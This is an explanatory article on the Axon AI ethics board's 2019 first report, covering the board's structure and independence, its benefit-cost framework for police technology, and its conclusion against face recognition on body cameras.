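# The Axon ethics board's first report (2019) and its framework for evaluating police technology

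## How the board was set up and how it worked, 2018 to 2019

In June 2019 an outside panel that advised Axon, the largest US maker of police body cameras, published a 42-page report on how the company should judge new artificial intelligence (AI) products for the police. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) set out a four-step framework of questions about a product's benefits and costs, and advised Axon against putting face recognition on its cameras.

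Axon accepted the report's recommendation against facial recognition on the day of publication, 27 June, which is mostly why the report drew notice. According to NPR's *Major Police Body Camera Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* (2019), Axon counted 48 of 79 major city police agencies in North America as customers. Some cities were adopting facial recognition. Detroit had reportedly signed a $1 million deal for software to monitor hundreds of cameras. Quartz, in *Axon, the maker of police body cams, won’t pursue facial recognition*, called Axon's decision a major step in policing and an example for other technology companies.

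Until 2017 Axon was called Taser International, named after the electroshock weapon it still sells. It changed its name as it shifted toward cameras and Axon Evidence, the online service where police agencies store their footage. That year it also bought two video-analysis businesses. MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* reported that the company wanted software that would help write police reports from footage and make stored video searchable. Real-time face recognition was a possible next product, and NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) noted that it could help Axon sell more software subscriptions.

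Axon announced the board on 26 April 2018, and its members first met that day at the company's headquarters in Scottsdale, Arizona. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law that works for democratic accountability in policing, later took over the board's staff work and helped produce the report.

### Powers and members

The board could only advise Axon. Its purpose was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Barry Friedman, the law professor who directs the Policing Project and sat on the board, told Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government, that he would have been surprised if the board had the power to block products. He also said in the site's article *Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns* that he did not intend to endorse anything Axon did. Another member, the privacy technologist Jeremy Gillula,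 told MuckRock that the board could not force anyone at Axon to do anything and that its power was "the ability to speak".

*Seeking Good Body Camera Policy*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, predicted at the launch that the board would have little if any effect without a veto. It argued that a working ethics board should be free to halt products, or at least to publish reviews of every Axon device. The first report partly meets the second standard, since it reviews one technology at length and in public.

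Axon (2018) named eight members at the start. Besides Friedman and Gillula they were:

- Ali Farhadi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who also ran an AI company
- Miles Brundage, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute
- Tracy Ann Kosa, a Stanford fellow who also taught law at Seattle University
- Jim Bueermann, president of the Police Foundation
- Vera Bumpers, chief of the Houston Metro Police Department
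- Walter McNeil, a Florida sheriff

In March 2019, Axon added Mecole Jordan, who led a coalition of community and religious organisations; Christy Lopez of Georgetown's law school; and Kathleen O'Toole, a former police chief of Seattle (Axon, 2019). This brought the board to eleven members. Axon picked the first members after consulting some of them. The original members suggested the later ones, and the sitting board ratified them.

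The full board met three times before the report, in Scottsdale in April 2018, New York that October and Seattle in April 2019. Meetings were usually spread over two days. Axon staff, regularly including chief executive Rick Smith, attended and joined the discussion. Between the second and third meetings, a subcommittee on face recognition also conferred by phone, with Axon employees taking part. The first report does not describe any session for members alone.

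### What Axon promised, and what it paid

At its first meeting the board established six operating principles, written as promises from Axon:

1. Axon would let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and would do so before launching it.
2. It would build tools that let others oversee how police used these technologies, and keep the board informed about them.
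3. It would explain the logic of its algorithms, what the models were for, how someone might misuse them and what Axon was doing to prevent that.
4. It would describe the data behind each model, the biases that data might contain and the steps it had taken against them.
5. It would list and describe every input an algorithm used when running.
6. It would explain its measures for data security and privacy.

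These commitments mostly require Axon to inform the board. They don't require the company to follow the board's advice or even respond to it, and they let Axon decide which products raise ethical concerns. Axon seems to have kept these commitments. The board described the company as "fastidious", to the point that Axon's presentations took up much of the early meetings and left members little time to talk among themselves.

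Members also signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They could not discuss a product while Axon was developing it, but could once Axon made it public. If Axon dropped the product, they could never discuss it. The board defended this restriction as necessary to get candid answers. It also said that in every case members knew of where they wanted to give the media information that the agreements arguably covered, Axon had agreed. The board believed that its deliberations had caused Axon to change which products it developed, but outsiders have little means of checking this because the agreements bar members from discussing any product they persuaded Axon to drop.

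Employees with ethical concerns could go to two ombudspeople, Kosa for the board and Mike Wagers for Axon. Kosa had met with staff by the time of the report. Wagers was outside the AI team's chain of command, but he was also Axon's liaison to the board and, according to NPR, the company's vice president of emerging markets, so an engineer who wanted to slow a product down might reasonably have preferred Kosa.

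Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, for a total of $15,000 per member and at most $165,000 for a board of eleven. It also paid travel costs. Some members declined the money or gave it away. Axon chose the Policing Project to staff the board and prepare the report, in part because members worried that meetings were not making enough progress. The other members heard of the choice and did not object. From then on, the Policing Project's staff largely drove the agenda. The Policing Project received $20,000 toward the cost of its work.

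Axon, the company under review, picked the first members, paid them, sat in on their discussions and chose their staff. The board still published criticism of the company, asked for a public reply, and reported that Axon had never refused a request for information. But almost all the evidence of good relations comes from the board itself, and face recognition was a fairly easy test of those relations. Smith had already said in August 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough for police work, so the board was not asking him to give up a product he was ready to sell. A harder test came in 2022, when Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones and nine of the twelve members resigned. Axon made the announcement without the consultation that the operating principles required, according to Friedman in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

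### The open letter of April 2018

On 26 April 2018, the board's first day, a coalition of 42 civil rights and community organisations publicly raised doubts about it in an open letter to the board. In *Civil Rights Groups Urge Strong Ethical Review of Axon's Police Technology* (2018), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights says it led the coalition with the nonprofit Upturn and Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology. Other signatories included the NAACP, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that put the full letter online (EFF, 2018).

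The coalition made four demands. It wanted the board to declare some products unethical in every circumstance, above all real-time face recognition on body cameras. It wanted the people most affected by police technology, including survivors of mass incarceration and police violence, at the centre of the board's work, and wrote that a process without them "will have no legitimacy". It wanted Axon to use every available means to limit unethical uses of its products after sale, and the board to recommend against selling a product if Axon could not limit such uses. It also wanted the board to review all of Axon's digital products, whether or not they used AI, and gave as examples Evidence.com (the older name for Axon Evidence) and Axon Citizen, through which the public can send tips and evidence to the police.

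Gillula worked for EFF, one of the signatories. EFF said he had joined the board in a personal capacity and had taken no part in writing or reviewing the letter.

The Axon AI Ethics Board reprinted the letter in full as an attachment to its report and answered much of it. It called itself more diverse than similar boards but "not as diverse as it should be", and acknowledged that nearly all its members were from the United States. It said Axon had invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice community, and regretted that most had declined. By June 2019 the board said it had "at least one member from affected communities", which fell far short of putting those communities at the centre. More people joined in 2020, and Biometric Update reported in *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members* that three of them raised the share of women and minorities.

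Some advocates had stayed away from the board partly because of its non-disclosure agreements. Members answered that they had weighed the same concern and "came to a different conclusion", because the agreements had encouraged frank talk with Axon staff without stopping anyone from criticising the company in public.

The board largely rejected the coalition's request about its scope. It wrote that it had neither the time nor the expertise to vet every product and update. Members received a short briefing on a new Taser, a new body camera and a new in-car camera, but did not deliberate about any of them. They chose to concentrate on AI products still under consideration or development. The report names two that Axon consulted them on, face recognition and a tool that helps agencies blur footage before releasing it. The narrower focus was practical and probably unavoidable for eleven people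 with two meetings a year. But it did not address the coalition's point that a store of police video raises ethical questions of its own and can supply the data for later AI products.

### Responsibility for misuse, and the question of the customer

The board was already arguing with Axon over an issue close to the coalition's third demand, which concerned limiting misuse after sale. In early meetings Axon held that it could not and should not dictate its customers' policies, and that it could not feasibly police misuse. Smith made a similar argument to NPR in May 2018. He said that some forces around the world use batons and guns abusively but that the police still need such tools, and that a risk of misuse is not enough reason to reject a technology.

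Board members replied that Axon already controlled some aspects of how its products worked in the field. They urged it to build products that, as far as possible, nobody could use in troubling ways, or that at least left records an auditor could check. The coalition had thought design choices were not enough on their own. It had proposed contract terms that would let Axon withdraw a product from an abusive agency, and had also proposed that Axon refuse to sell some features to agencies without proper safeguards. Neither idea appears among the board's recommendations to Axon.

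One reason may be that members did not all want the company to set rules for the police. Gillula told MuckRock in February 2019 that he agreed it was not Axon's place to decide such policies, though it should press its customers to have and publish them. The Cato Institute commentary suggested that Axon had a commercial reason to resist. Dozens of large police departments had poor body camera policies, so selling only to departments with good ones would mean selling fewer cameras. The board reported that Axon had listened and that "Time will tell where it leads".

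The second argument was about who Axon's customer was. Axon marketed and sold its products to police and public safety agencies, but board members described themselves as "emphatic" that the real customer was the community those agencies serve, and that Axon should design and market its products accordingly. Friedman told NPR that Axon's willingness to hear this was among the most encouraging signs.

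The claim that residents are Axon's customers works better as an instruction to designers than as a literal statement, which is false because residents do not sign the contracts and cannot take their business elsewhere. Under the framework, saving officers time is not enough to justify a feature; someone also has to explain what the public gains from it. The argument had some effect on Axon. In *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*, the Policing Project credited it with Axon's creation of a Community Coalition to work with product teams and its hiring of Regina Holloway as its first vice president of community impact. Holloway had been a senior program manager at the Policing Project, so her hiring gave the community an experienced advocate inside the company, but also brought the company and its reviewers closer together.

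### Lessons for other ethics boards

The members regarded boards like theirs as "still very much an experiment" and wrote up their working methods so that others could learn from them. Google and Microsoft also had internal AI ethics boards at the time, but had disclosed little about their members or work, according to MuckRock.

One lesson was that advising takes repeated exchanges, because members need time to absorb information, submit written questions and return to a subject. Another was that a board of eleven cannot stand in for the public, so the company also has to talk to the public. For instance, the board thought Axon could publish more of its research on reducing algorithmic bias. Not every company can have an ethics board or send every product through one, so the board wanted engineers to have their own checklists. It had already persuaded Axon to give its AI developers a day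 of training on implicit bias (prejudice that people hold without being aware of it).

Above all, the board stressed that companies should bring reviewers in early, preferably before anyone starts designing the product. At that stage reviewers can steer the research, ask for features such as audit trails while these are still cheap to add, or talk the company out of the idea. Later, the company has already spent its money and changes are expensive. The board had learned this partly from experience. In one case, members found out that a product was being developed only shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. They saw no ill intent, and Axon responded by fitting meetings to its development schedule and sending briefings ahead, often as short videos. However, the first operating principle still set only one firm deadline for consulting the board, the product's launch. The board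 recommended that Axon instead involve it at "the earliest possible stages".

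## The four steps and the questions on benefits and costs

Reviewers who come in early often have little to review. Axon brought the board everything from hypothetical uses to finished software, and the Axon AI Ethics Board wanted one tool that could guide its discussions of all of them. The framework grew out of those discussions, and the board called it a work in progress. It is a kind of benefit-cost analysis that looks at one use case at a time, meaning one specific use of a technology. It has four steps:

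1. Describe the use case, but leave the details of the product's design open.
2. Begin to evaluate the potential benefits, including unintended ones.
3. Begin to evaluate the potential costs, again including unintended ones.
4. Look for design choices and features that increase the benefits and reduce the costs.

Starting from a use case makes sense because one device can have very different uses. An automated licence plate reader is a camera system that reads passing plates and usually checks them against a list. The police can use it to look for a kidnapped child or to collect parking fines. The board applied the framework to plate readers in its *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (October 2019). It did not explain why the design should stay open in step 1, but the reason is probably that step 4 involves adjusting the design, which can't be done if engineers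 have already fixed it.

The process returns to earlier steps because a design change can alter the earlier answers. Suppose a plate reader deletes every scan that doesn't match a wanted vehicle. That removes most of the privacy harm, since nobody can later trace where ordinary drivers went. It also removes a benefit, because detectives can no longer look up which cars were near a crime scene. Anyone who proposes the deletion at step 4 therefore has to reassess both the benefits and the harms.

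The evaluation of a use case can also end at step 2, "because we cannot identify a meaningful benefit", as some of the board's own discussions did. Without a benefit, no cost is justified, so there is no need to assess the costs.

In practice the board was less strict than this suggests. In its second report it repeated that there is no reason to continue if a technology has no concrete benefits, and it found the evidence for plate readers' benefits "remarkably lacking". It still assessed the costs and made 15 recommendations. It had some reason to continue, since it thought benefits such as finding stolen cars might be quite real, and many police agencies already had the readers. But step 2 seems to let a product through if its benefit is plausible, even when it is unproven.

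### The four benefit questions

The board first asks what specific problem the product should solve. The problem can lie in police methods, in society or in the internal running of a department. If it is a law enforcement problem, the answer must include the public safety goal behind it, because the board refuses to treat "law enforcement needs" as an end in itself. Without this rule, the justification can become circular, with a tool said to meet a police need because the police want it.

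Plate readers show why the rule matters. Officers who have them make more arrests and recover more stolen vehicles (140% more in one study), so an agency could reasonably say that the product works. But the Axon AI Ethics Board found little evidence that the extra arrests reduce crime, and the few studies of the question suggested that they don't. The board was also "loath" to call extra revenue a benefit, though it accepted that some local governments might.

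The next question is how large the problem is. It identifies products that solve a real but rare problem. When the board discussed face recognition, it wanted real-world evidence of whether a problem existed and how large it was.

The board then asks how certain it is that the technology will help, and breaks this into four questions. Has anyone evaluated the product, inside or outside the company? Could poor performance limit its effect? Will the benefits reach all parts of society evenly? What countermeasures might people take?

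Showing that a device works is not enough to establish its benefits, as data from Maryland illustrate. The ACLU examined more than 29 million license plate reads from the first half of 2012. Only 0.2% matched anything on a list, and 97% of those matches were for a suspended or revoked registration or an emissions violation. The remaining matches, roughly 1,700, were for everything else, including stolen cars and violent crime.

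The board asks how much of a technology's expected benefit would disappear if people used countermeasures. For example, criminals who know that patrol cars read license plates can steal or swap plates, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. A tool can therefore lose much of its value against serious offenders and still work well on people with an unpaid ticket.

The last question on benefits is whether the technology could have side benefits. It could reduce the criminalisation of minor offences, give people more control over their data, reduce bias, improve transparency or public trust, help the police comply with the US constitution, or benefit society in some other way. For example, plate readers that alerted officers only to serious matters might lead them to make fewer stops on thin pretexts. The board liked this idea but had seen no evidence that it happens.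 The five named topics also appear in the questions on costs, which is sensible because the same tool can help or harm in each area depending on how an agency uses it.

### The seven cost questions

The board uses "costs" to mean mainly social costs, and it warned that costs that are easy to quantify can seem more important than those that are hard to value. Its first question about costs is whether anyone could use or misuse the technology in ways the use case does not cover, since the description in step 1 reflects only how the seller imagines the product. For example, some officers have used license plate reader data to stalk people.

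The next cost is greater criminalisation, by which the board means more stops, tickets, arrests and jail terms, along with counterproductive policing. The board treats more enforcement, which vendors might count as success, as a cost to weigh against its justification, partly because heavy enforcement of minor offences can make residents less willing to report crimes or cooperate with the police.

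On privacy, the board asks what data the product captures and from whom, how the data is combined or mined, how long it is kept, who owns it, who has access to it and how it is secured. These details matter because most of the harm can come after collection. A single license plate scan reveals little, but years of scans can show where a driver worships or which protests they attend. Security is also often poor. A 2015 investigation found more than 100 plate reader systems exposed online, and a similar one in 2018 found that anyone could search information from more than 150 cameras.

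The question on racial and other bias has two parts, disparities in design and disparities in operation. Disparities in design are faults in the technology itself, such as an algorithm that works worse for some groups because its training data underrepresented them. Disparities in operation come from how people use the technology. Plate readers on patrol cars go where officers go, and departments send more officers to areas they regard as high-crime, which tend to be poor and minority neighbourhoods. EFF examined plate reader data from Oakland, California, and found more scanning in areas with more Black and Latino residents.

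A plate reader that made no errors would produce the same pattern. Engineers can look for a design flaw in the laboratory and perhaps fix it with better data, but better data won't change where patrol cars go. Other features might help. Axon told the board it could track how scans concentrate in particular neighbourhoods so that agencies could correct imbalances. Laura Moy argues in *A Taxonomy of Police Technology's Racial Inequity Problems* (2021) that people need to define the problem more clearly before they can judge whether a technology makes inequity worse.

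Transparency also has two parts, how Axon communicates with the public and how police agencies do. The board had reason to ask about companies, since some plate reader vendors' contracts barred agencies from disclosing their agreements. Such secrecy also makes every other cost harder to see.

The board then asks whether the technology risks violating legal rights, directly or indirectly. Its examples are unlawful searches and arrests, excessive force, violations of the First Amendment (which protects speech, religion and assembly) and failures to disclose evidence to defendants. Disclosure matters for Axon because it stores so much police footage.

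The final question is a catch-all for costs that nobody has considered yet, with five prompts:

- effects on particular groups, such as children, LGBTQ communities or poor people
- a history that gives some communities reason to distrust the technology
- mission creep
- how the rest of the industry will respond to Axon's precedent
- effects on human rights in other countries, which matter because Axon also sells abroad

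Mission creep happens when a tool approved for one use spreads to others, gradually or after a critical event. It overlaps with the question about misuse, but each new use may be legal and even popular. Local police in the US first used plate readers in the 1990s to find stolen cars. The systems can now also flag unpaid tickets, expired insurance, open warrants, unpaid property taxes and supposed gang membership. A council that approved readers for car theft may never have considered these uses. A shocking crime can speed this up, because officials will find it hard to refuse a new use for a tool the police already own. Reviewers therefore have to think about which uses will be tempting later.

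The prompt about precedent matters especially for Axon because of its size. If Axon adds a feature, competitors may feel that they need it too, and some may offer it with fewer safeguards, so even a careful Axon product could lead to harm. The board lists precedent only as a cost, but its work on plate readers suggests that precedent can also be a benefit. Early mobile readers cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle, and Axon planned to build a cheap version into its dashboard cameras, which would let agencies equip whole fleets. The board feared a race to the bottom among vendors, but it also hoped that if one prominent company built in controls, communities would insist on similar controls from others.

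### An example: software that redacts footage

Axon's software for redacting body camera footage shows how the steps fit together. The board strongly supported this kind of software but did not publish a step-by-step assessment of it, so this example is an illustration, not the board's analysis.

**Step 1 is the use case.** Before releasing body camera footage, a police agency or prosecutor has to blur faces and other private details. Axon launched Redaction Assistant for this purpose in spring 2019. The software draws boxes around faces, licence plates and screens in the video, and an employee confirms what to blur.

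**Step 2** covers the benefits. According to Axon (2019), agencies were spending up to eight hours redacting each hour of video by hand. Saving that time meets a law enforcement need, but the board supported faster redaction because it would benefit the public. Body cameras were supposed to provide transparency, which is undermined when agencies fail to release footage or when redaction makes release expensive. Blurring also protects bystanders' privacy.

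As for certainty, Axon reported that the City of Kent's law department cut its redaction workload by 81% in the first three weeks of a trial. That is a large effect, but it comes from a short trial in one office, reported by the seller, and it measures labour rather than how much footage reached the public. In *Faster, smarter redaction* (2024), Axon still described growing backlogs at many agencies and attributed them to more digital evidence and more records requests. The software probably helps with transparency, but a count of videos released would be better evidence.

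Step 3 covers the costs. If the software misses a face and nobody notices, the agency may expose a bystander. Bias in design matters because a detector that missed some groups' faces more often would expose those people more often. The board understood that Axon's research had so far focused on making the training data for face detection more representative. Too much blurring could also hide what an officer did.

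The hardest cost to address, which the board raised in a footnote, is that Axon could adapt what it learned about detecting and tracking faces to other uses. Redaction relies on face detection, which finds faces without identifying them. Axon was also working on face re-identification, which finds where the same face recurs in a video, but had not yet released it in a product. Neither technique identifies anyone by name, but the board observed that "knowledge is of course knowledge" and that Axon would retain it. A company that can follow an unnamed face through a video is probably closer to being able to identify the person.

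**Step 4, the design.** Axon had already decided that the software would not identify people or classify them by race, age or gender, and that an employee would confirm each box. Confirmation catches wrong boxes more easily than missing ones, so a careful agency would also have someone watch the whole video. That takes time and reduces the saving from step 2, a small example of how a later step can lead back to an earlier one. No feature can deal with the problem in the footnote, which is that Axon keeps what its engineers have learned. Only limits on the company's future products can address that.

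### Limits of the framework

Answering all eleven questions produces a long list of considerations but no rule for turning it into a decision, since the framework has no weights or scores. Two reviewers could agree on every answer about redaction and still disagree about how many exposed bystanders are too many. The board anticipated this objection, writing that the framework is "not intended to be a calculator", and doubted that anyone could build one for a subject so dependent on values. It favoured quantifying benefits and costs where possible, but found that it often couldn't. It still thought the framework useful for drawing attention to issues "that are not always immediately apparent".

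This is a good answer to anyone who wants scores, which would probably have been falsely precise guesses, but a weaker one to anyone who wants limits, because reviewers can rule something out without calculating anything. The coalition behind the 2018 open letter had asked for such limits when it called some products unethical in every circumstance. The framework has an explicit exit for products without a benefit but none for products with an intolerable cost, and even a risk to constitutional rights is one of seven cost questions.

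The questions also leave out alternatives. The board said in its discussion of face recognition that it is always essential to ask "compared to what?", but the framework doesn't require users to say how the police handle a problem now or what else might solve it. For example, redaction software could pass every question even if hiring another clerk would be a better choice.

The board deliberately left out financial costs. In a footnote, it acknowledged that a true benefit-cost analysis must include costs such as long-term data storage, but said it was concentrating on ethics. It advised Axon's customers and their communities to consider opportunity costs themselves. Leaving out money probably helps reviewers keep in mind harms that have no price, but money and ethics are hard to separate. For example, the expense of redaction was one of the board's reasons for supporting the software.

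The Policing Project, which staffs the board, takes a broader approach in *Applying CBA to Public Safety*. It describes a study of gunshot detectors, done with the police and an economist in St. Louis County, Missouri, that covers the technology's cost as well as its effect on gun violence. An agency deciding whether to buy a product needs that kind of study too.

More basically, many of the answers don't exist when reviewers need them. The board accepted that more of the information would be speculative early in a product's life. Police had used plate readers for over 20 years, yet the board concluded that nobody could weigh their benefits against their costs without better data. Friedman, Heydari and colleagues (2023) likewise write in *Policing Police Tech* that the public safety benefits of new police products are too often unproven.

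Joh (2025) argues in *Police Technology Experiments* that police surveillance technologies function as experiments on human subjects, often with unintended effects and unforeseen problems. If so, even a careful review before launch will miss some important costs. The framework loops back from design to benefits and costs, but it has no step for reassessing them after the police have used a product for a year.

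The framework also does not assign anyone to answer the questions, check the answers or act on them. To remedy this, the board wanted Axon to turn the framework into in-house checklists and protocols for engineers and product managers. Axon later brought the framework into its product development, according to the *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*.

However, the people filling in the checklists would often be working on the product under review, for a company that hoped to sell it. The board also did not say who at Axon should be required to stop a product if the answers were bad.

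## The framework applied to face recognition on body cameras

In its first year, the board spent more time on face recognition than on anything except the framework itself. People were already discussing the technology for body cameras, and the board thought any use of it could greatly affect society. Members spent a long time learning how it worked and what its critics objected to, and they sent Axon detailed questions about what its cameras could do.

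Axon distinguished three techniques that are loosely called "face recognition". Face matching, which is what most people mean by the term, compares a face with a database to find out who the person is. Detection and re-identification don't reveal who anyone is, and Axon was developing them mainly for its redaction software.

Axon told its AI Ethics Board that no employee was working on putting face matching into a product, though the company was following research on matching and doing some of its own. The board's objections were mostly to matching.

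### Three use cases

The board and Axon employees imagined how police might use a body camera that could match faces, and the board discussed three uses that seemed fairly uncontroversial. Axon was not necessarily planning any of them. Such uses make a good test because if even they raise problems, more controversial ones will too. The board didn't approve or reject any of the three, but it found each more complicated than it had seemed.

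In the first scenario, an officer stops a driver who has forgotten her licence, and the camera confirms who she is. This could save her a trip to the police station, which the board considered a great potential benefit. But nobody knew how often such trips happen. The board's law enforcement members asked informally and heard that the problem might be common enough. The board also wanted to know how officers now handle drivers without a licence. If they can usually find the driver's record from her name and date of birth, for example, face matching adds little.

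The board considered allowing the scan only with the driver's consent, but doubted that this would solve the problem. People often don't feel free to refuse a police officer, and some fear what will happen if they do. The board cited an analysis of 18 million traffic stops in North Carolina, which found that Black men were twice as likely as white men to be searched by consent. A driver without her licence is in an especially weak position to refuse, since she may be taken to the police station if she does.

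The second use was finding missing people whose families had added them to a database, such as abducted children or older people with dementia. The board found this the most compelling case, and the idea still has appeal. The R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, opens with an imagined body camera that spots a missing 15-year-old at a county fair.

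Here the board questioned whether the police, rather than a third party, should hold the database. It also worried that a missed match could lead an officer to wrongly rule out the missing child. Consent is a problem too. The family agrees to the search, but the missing person may be an adult hiding from a violent relative, and the camera has to scan everyone else at the fair.

The third use was a short "most wanted" list drawn up by local police. The board saw many benefits in finding the most serious violent offenders. However, the obvious source for such a list is open arrest warrants, and the vast majority are for minor offences. In early 2019 New Jersey's Supreme Court dismissed nearly 790,000 old warrants for offences such as speeding and parking violations. Warrants are also unevenly distributed by race. In Ferguson, Missouri, 92% of the arrest warrants that the municipal court issued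 in 2013 were in cases against African Americans.

A list of a few murderers could therefore grow to include people with unpaid tickets, without any change to the camera. Even a list limited to more serious cases can be long. Police in Edmonton, Canada, used a list of about 7,000 people when they tested face matching on body cameras in late 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

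### The six conclusions

From these discussions and its reading, the board reached six conclusions:

1. Face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. At the least, it had to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, ethnicities, genders and other groups.
2. People should discuss false positives and false negatives instead of "accuracy". Which error matters more depends on the use.
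3. The board would not endorse face recognition that users could completely customise.
4. No jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process in which the public can object.
5. Companies should develop face recognition products only where evidence shows a benefit. Until then, there is no need to discuss costs.
6. Anyone judging a use has to consider how policing really works and what the technology can really do.

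The board objected that a reliability claim such as "99% accurate" means nothing without specifying conditions such as camera movement and the distance, angle and lighting of the face. A system may do very well when it compares a booking photo with old mugshots but badly on video from a walking officer's chest. The board understood that face recognition on body cameras produced many false positives and false negatives, and that both were more common for people of color, women and the young. Because policing already has large racial disparities, the board called this uneven performance "a complete non-starter".

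The board's call for realism also covered hardware. In 2019 a body camera's battery could not support continuous streaming and face scanning through a shift, so an officer would probably have to trigger each scan. The board saw a chance to add controls at that point, such as requiring the officer to state a reason aloud or get a supervisor's approval. But it knew that hardware would change. R Street Institute notes that body cameras can now stream live, so controls that exist only because of weak batteries won't last.

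The board objected to customisable systems because it feared mission creep. It distinguished a platform, which police can use as they like, from a product that the seller restricts to certain uses. It could imagine approving only a restricted product, because there are too many police agencies and they have a long history of using new technology irresponsibly. It suggested a camera that checks a face once and keeps no image, as on Snapchat, and technical locks to stop anyone from installing a less accurate or more biased algorithm.

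This preference is sensible but leaves gaps. A product that can only search a most wanted list still lets the police decide who is on the list. Officers can also run footage from an Axon camera through another company's software, as NPR pointed out. The board accepted that companies could not fully regulate themselves and called for legislation. It thought courts were too slow to regulate the technology alone and warrants were poorly suited to controlling mass surveillance.

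The board used the choice of database to show why the public should have a say. Some people prefer that police search only mugshots, because this limits the number of people the system can identify. Others object that mugshots reflect decades of unequal arrests, and would rather use driver's licence photos so that the burden falls more evenly. Both views are reasonable, but police officials often decide alone. The board wanted institutions other than the police to take part, with judicial review for people whom the political process fails to protect, but it didn't insist on a public vote.

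### False positives and false negatives

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face matching algorithms. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, explains that the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

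Suppose that police cameras scan 10,000 faces and that 5 belong to people on a watch list. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Listed people detected | False alerts | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 98% | about 100 | about 5 |
| Medium | 0.1% | 90% | about 10 | 4 or 5 |
| High | 0.01% | 60% | about 1 | 3 |

At the medium threshold, the system classifies about 99.9% of faces correctly, but about two in three of its alerts are wrong. Almost no one who walks past is on the list, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than there are people to find.

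The board thought one could make a good argument for accepting more false positives when looking for a missing person with dementia. If the alert is wrong, an officer has a short conversation with someone who turns out to be fine. With a most wanted list, a false alert may lead an armed officer to expect a dangerous criminal and treat an innocent person as one.

When error rates are unequal, some groups receive more than their share of false alerts. If the false positive rate were 0.4% for a group that made up a fifth of the crowd and 0.1% for everyone else, that group would receive half of the false alerts. A single accuracy figure does not show such differences. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) describes a system with an overall accuracy of 75.47% whose error rates varied significantly between groups.

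A longer list also gives more chances for a false match, because many algorithms compare each face with every entry. In a toy example from NIST, any two women have a 1 in 100,000 chance of falsely matching, so a woman checked against 20,000 others has almost a 1 in 5 chance of matching somebody. Some algorithms avoid this increase in false matches. With the others, adding minor warrants to a most wanted list would also lead police to stop more people who aren't wanted for anything.

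### How reliable the technology is now

The best algorithms have become very accurate on good photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's latest mugshot tests, including one that searched 12 million identities. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry made. NIST writes that leading algorithms increasingly tolerate poor images too.

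Equal performance across groups is further off. NIST finds that even leading algorithms generally make more errors for some groups than for others, and that the gaps are much larger for false positives than for false negatives. With exceptions, false positives are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. Missing-person alerts are often about the old and the very young.

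The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST estimated that one algorithm would confuse two West African women about 60 times as often as two Eastern European women, while another would do so about 4 times as often. Some developers have reduced these differences since 2019, and IDEMIA says it is in the top tier for fairness on false positives. A careful buyer could therefore do much better than average, though a fourfold gap is still some way from the "something approaching parity" that the board wanted.

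All of these results come from still photographs, many taken with the subject's cooperation. Recognizing faces in body camera footage is harder. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can cause more misses for dark-skinned people, and that a camera at the wrong height can do the same for very tall or short people. With a camera on an officer's chest, there is no photographer to correct the lighting or the height.

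The best recent evidence on poor images is an experiment with artificial faces. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated faces and degraded them by changing contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution, then searched for each face in a database of 167 using a widely available open-source algorithm.

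Blur and low resolution caused the most misses. False positives were much rarer. They were generally most frequent when the image was close to its original quality, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many. Error rates were higher for women and Black people, and highest for Black women. As image quality fell, the gaps between groups grew for misses but shrank for false positives.

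If body cameras behave the same way, a blurry image will usually cause the system to miss someone, which reduces the benefit of the technology. Cuellar and colleagues point out that investigators are least likely to question a match that looks good, so a clear image may be riskier for bystanders. But the experiment changed one feature at a time, while a street at night combines several. It also used a database of 167, which is tiny compared with most police lists.

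According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, Essex Police in England paused live face recognition after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias. The software came from Corsight, which also supplied the Edmonton trial. The board's demand for far greater accuracy now looks achievable, and the best algorithms probably meet it on good photographs. But nobody seems to have shown that they meet it on body camera video, and most algorithms still fail the demand for equal performance even on good photographs.

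### "Not yet" or never

The board's two conditions were minimums. If companies met them, the board would again consider whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be ethical. Friedman told the New York Times that "we don't need to say another word" until the accuracy problem was fixed, and that fixing it could take years, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*.

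The coalition behind the 2018 open letter had wanted Axon to permanently rule out real-time face recognition on body camera video, writing that "no policy or safeguard" could reduce the risks enough.

Part of the board's case was that no system will be perfect, that errors will probably fall more on some groups, and that an armed officer who gets a false alert may kill someone. Human checks are a weak defence against such errors. The R Street Institute cites a Washington Post count of at least eight Americans whom police wrongfully arrested after false matches. It also cites the case of a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail over frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Investigators in such cases normally have time to check a match, while an officer on the street may have only seconds.

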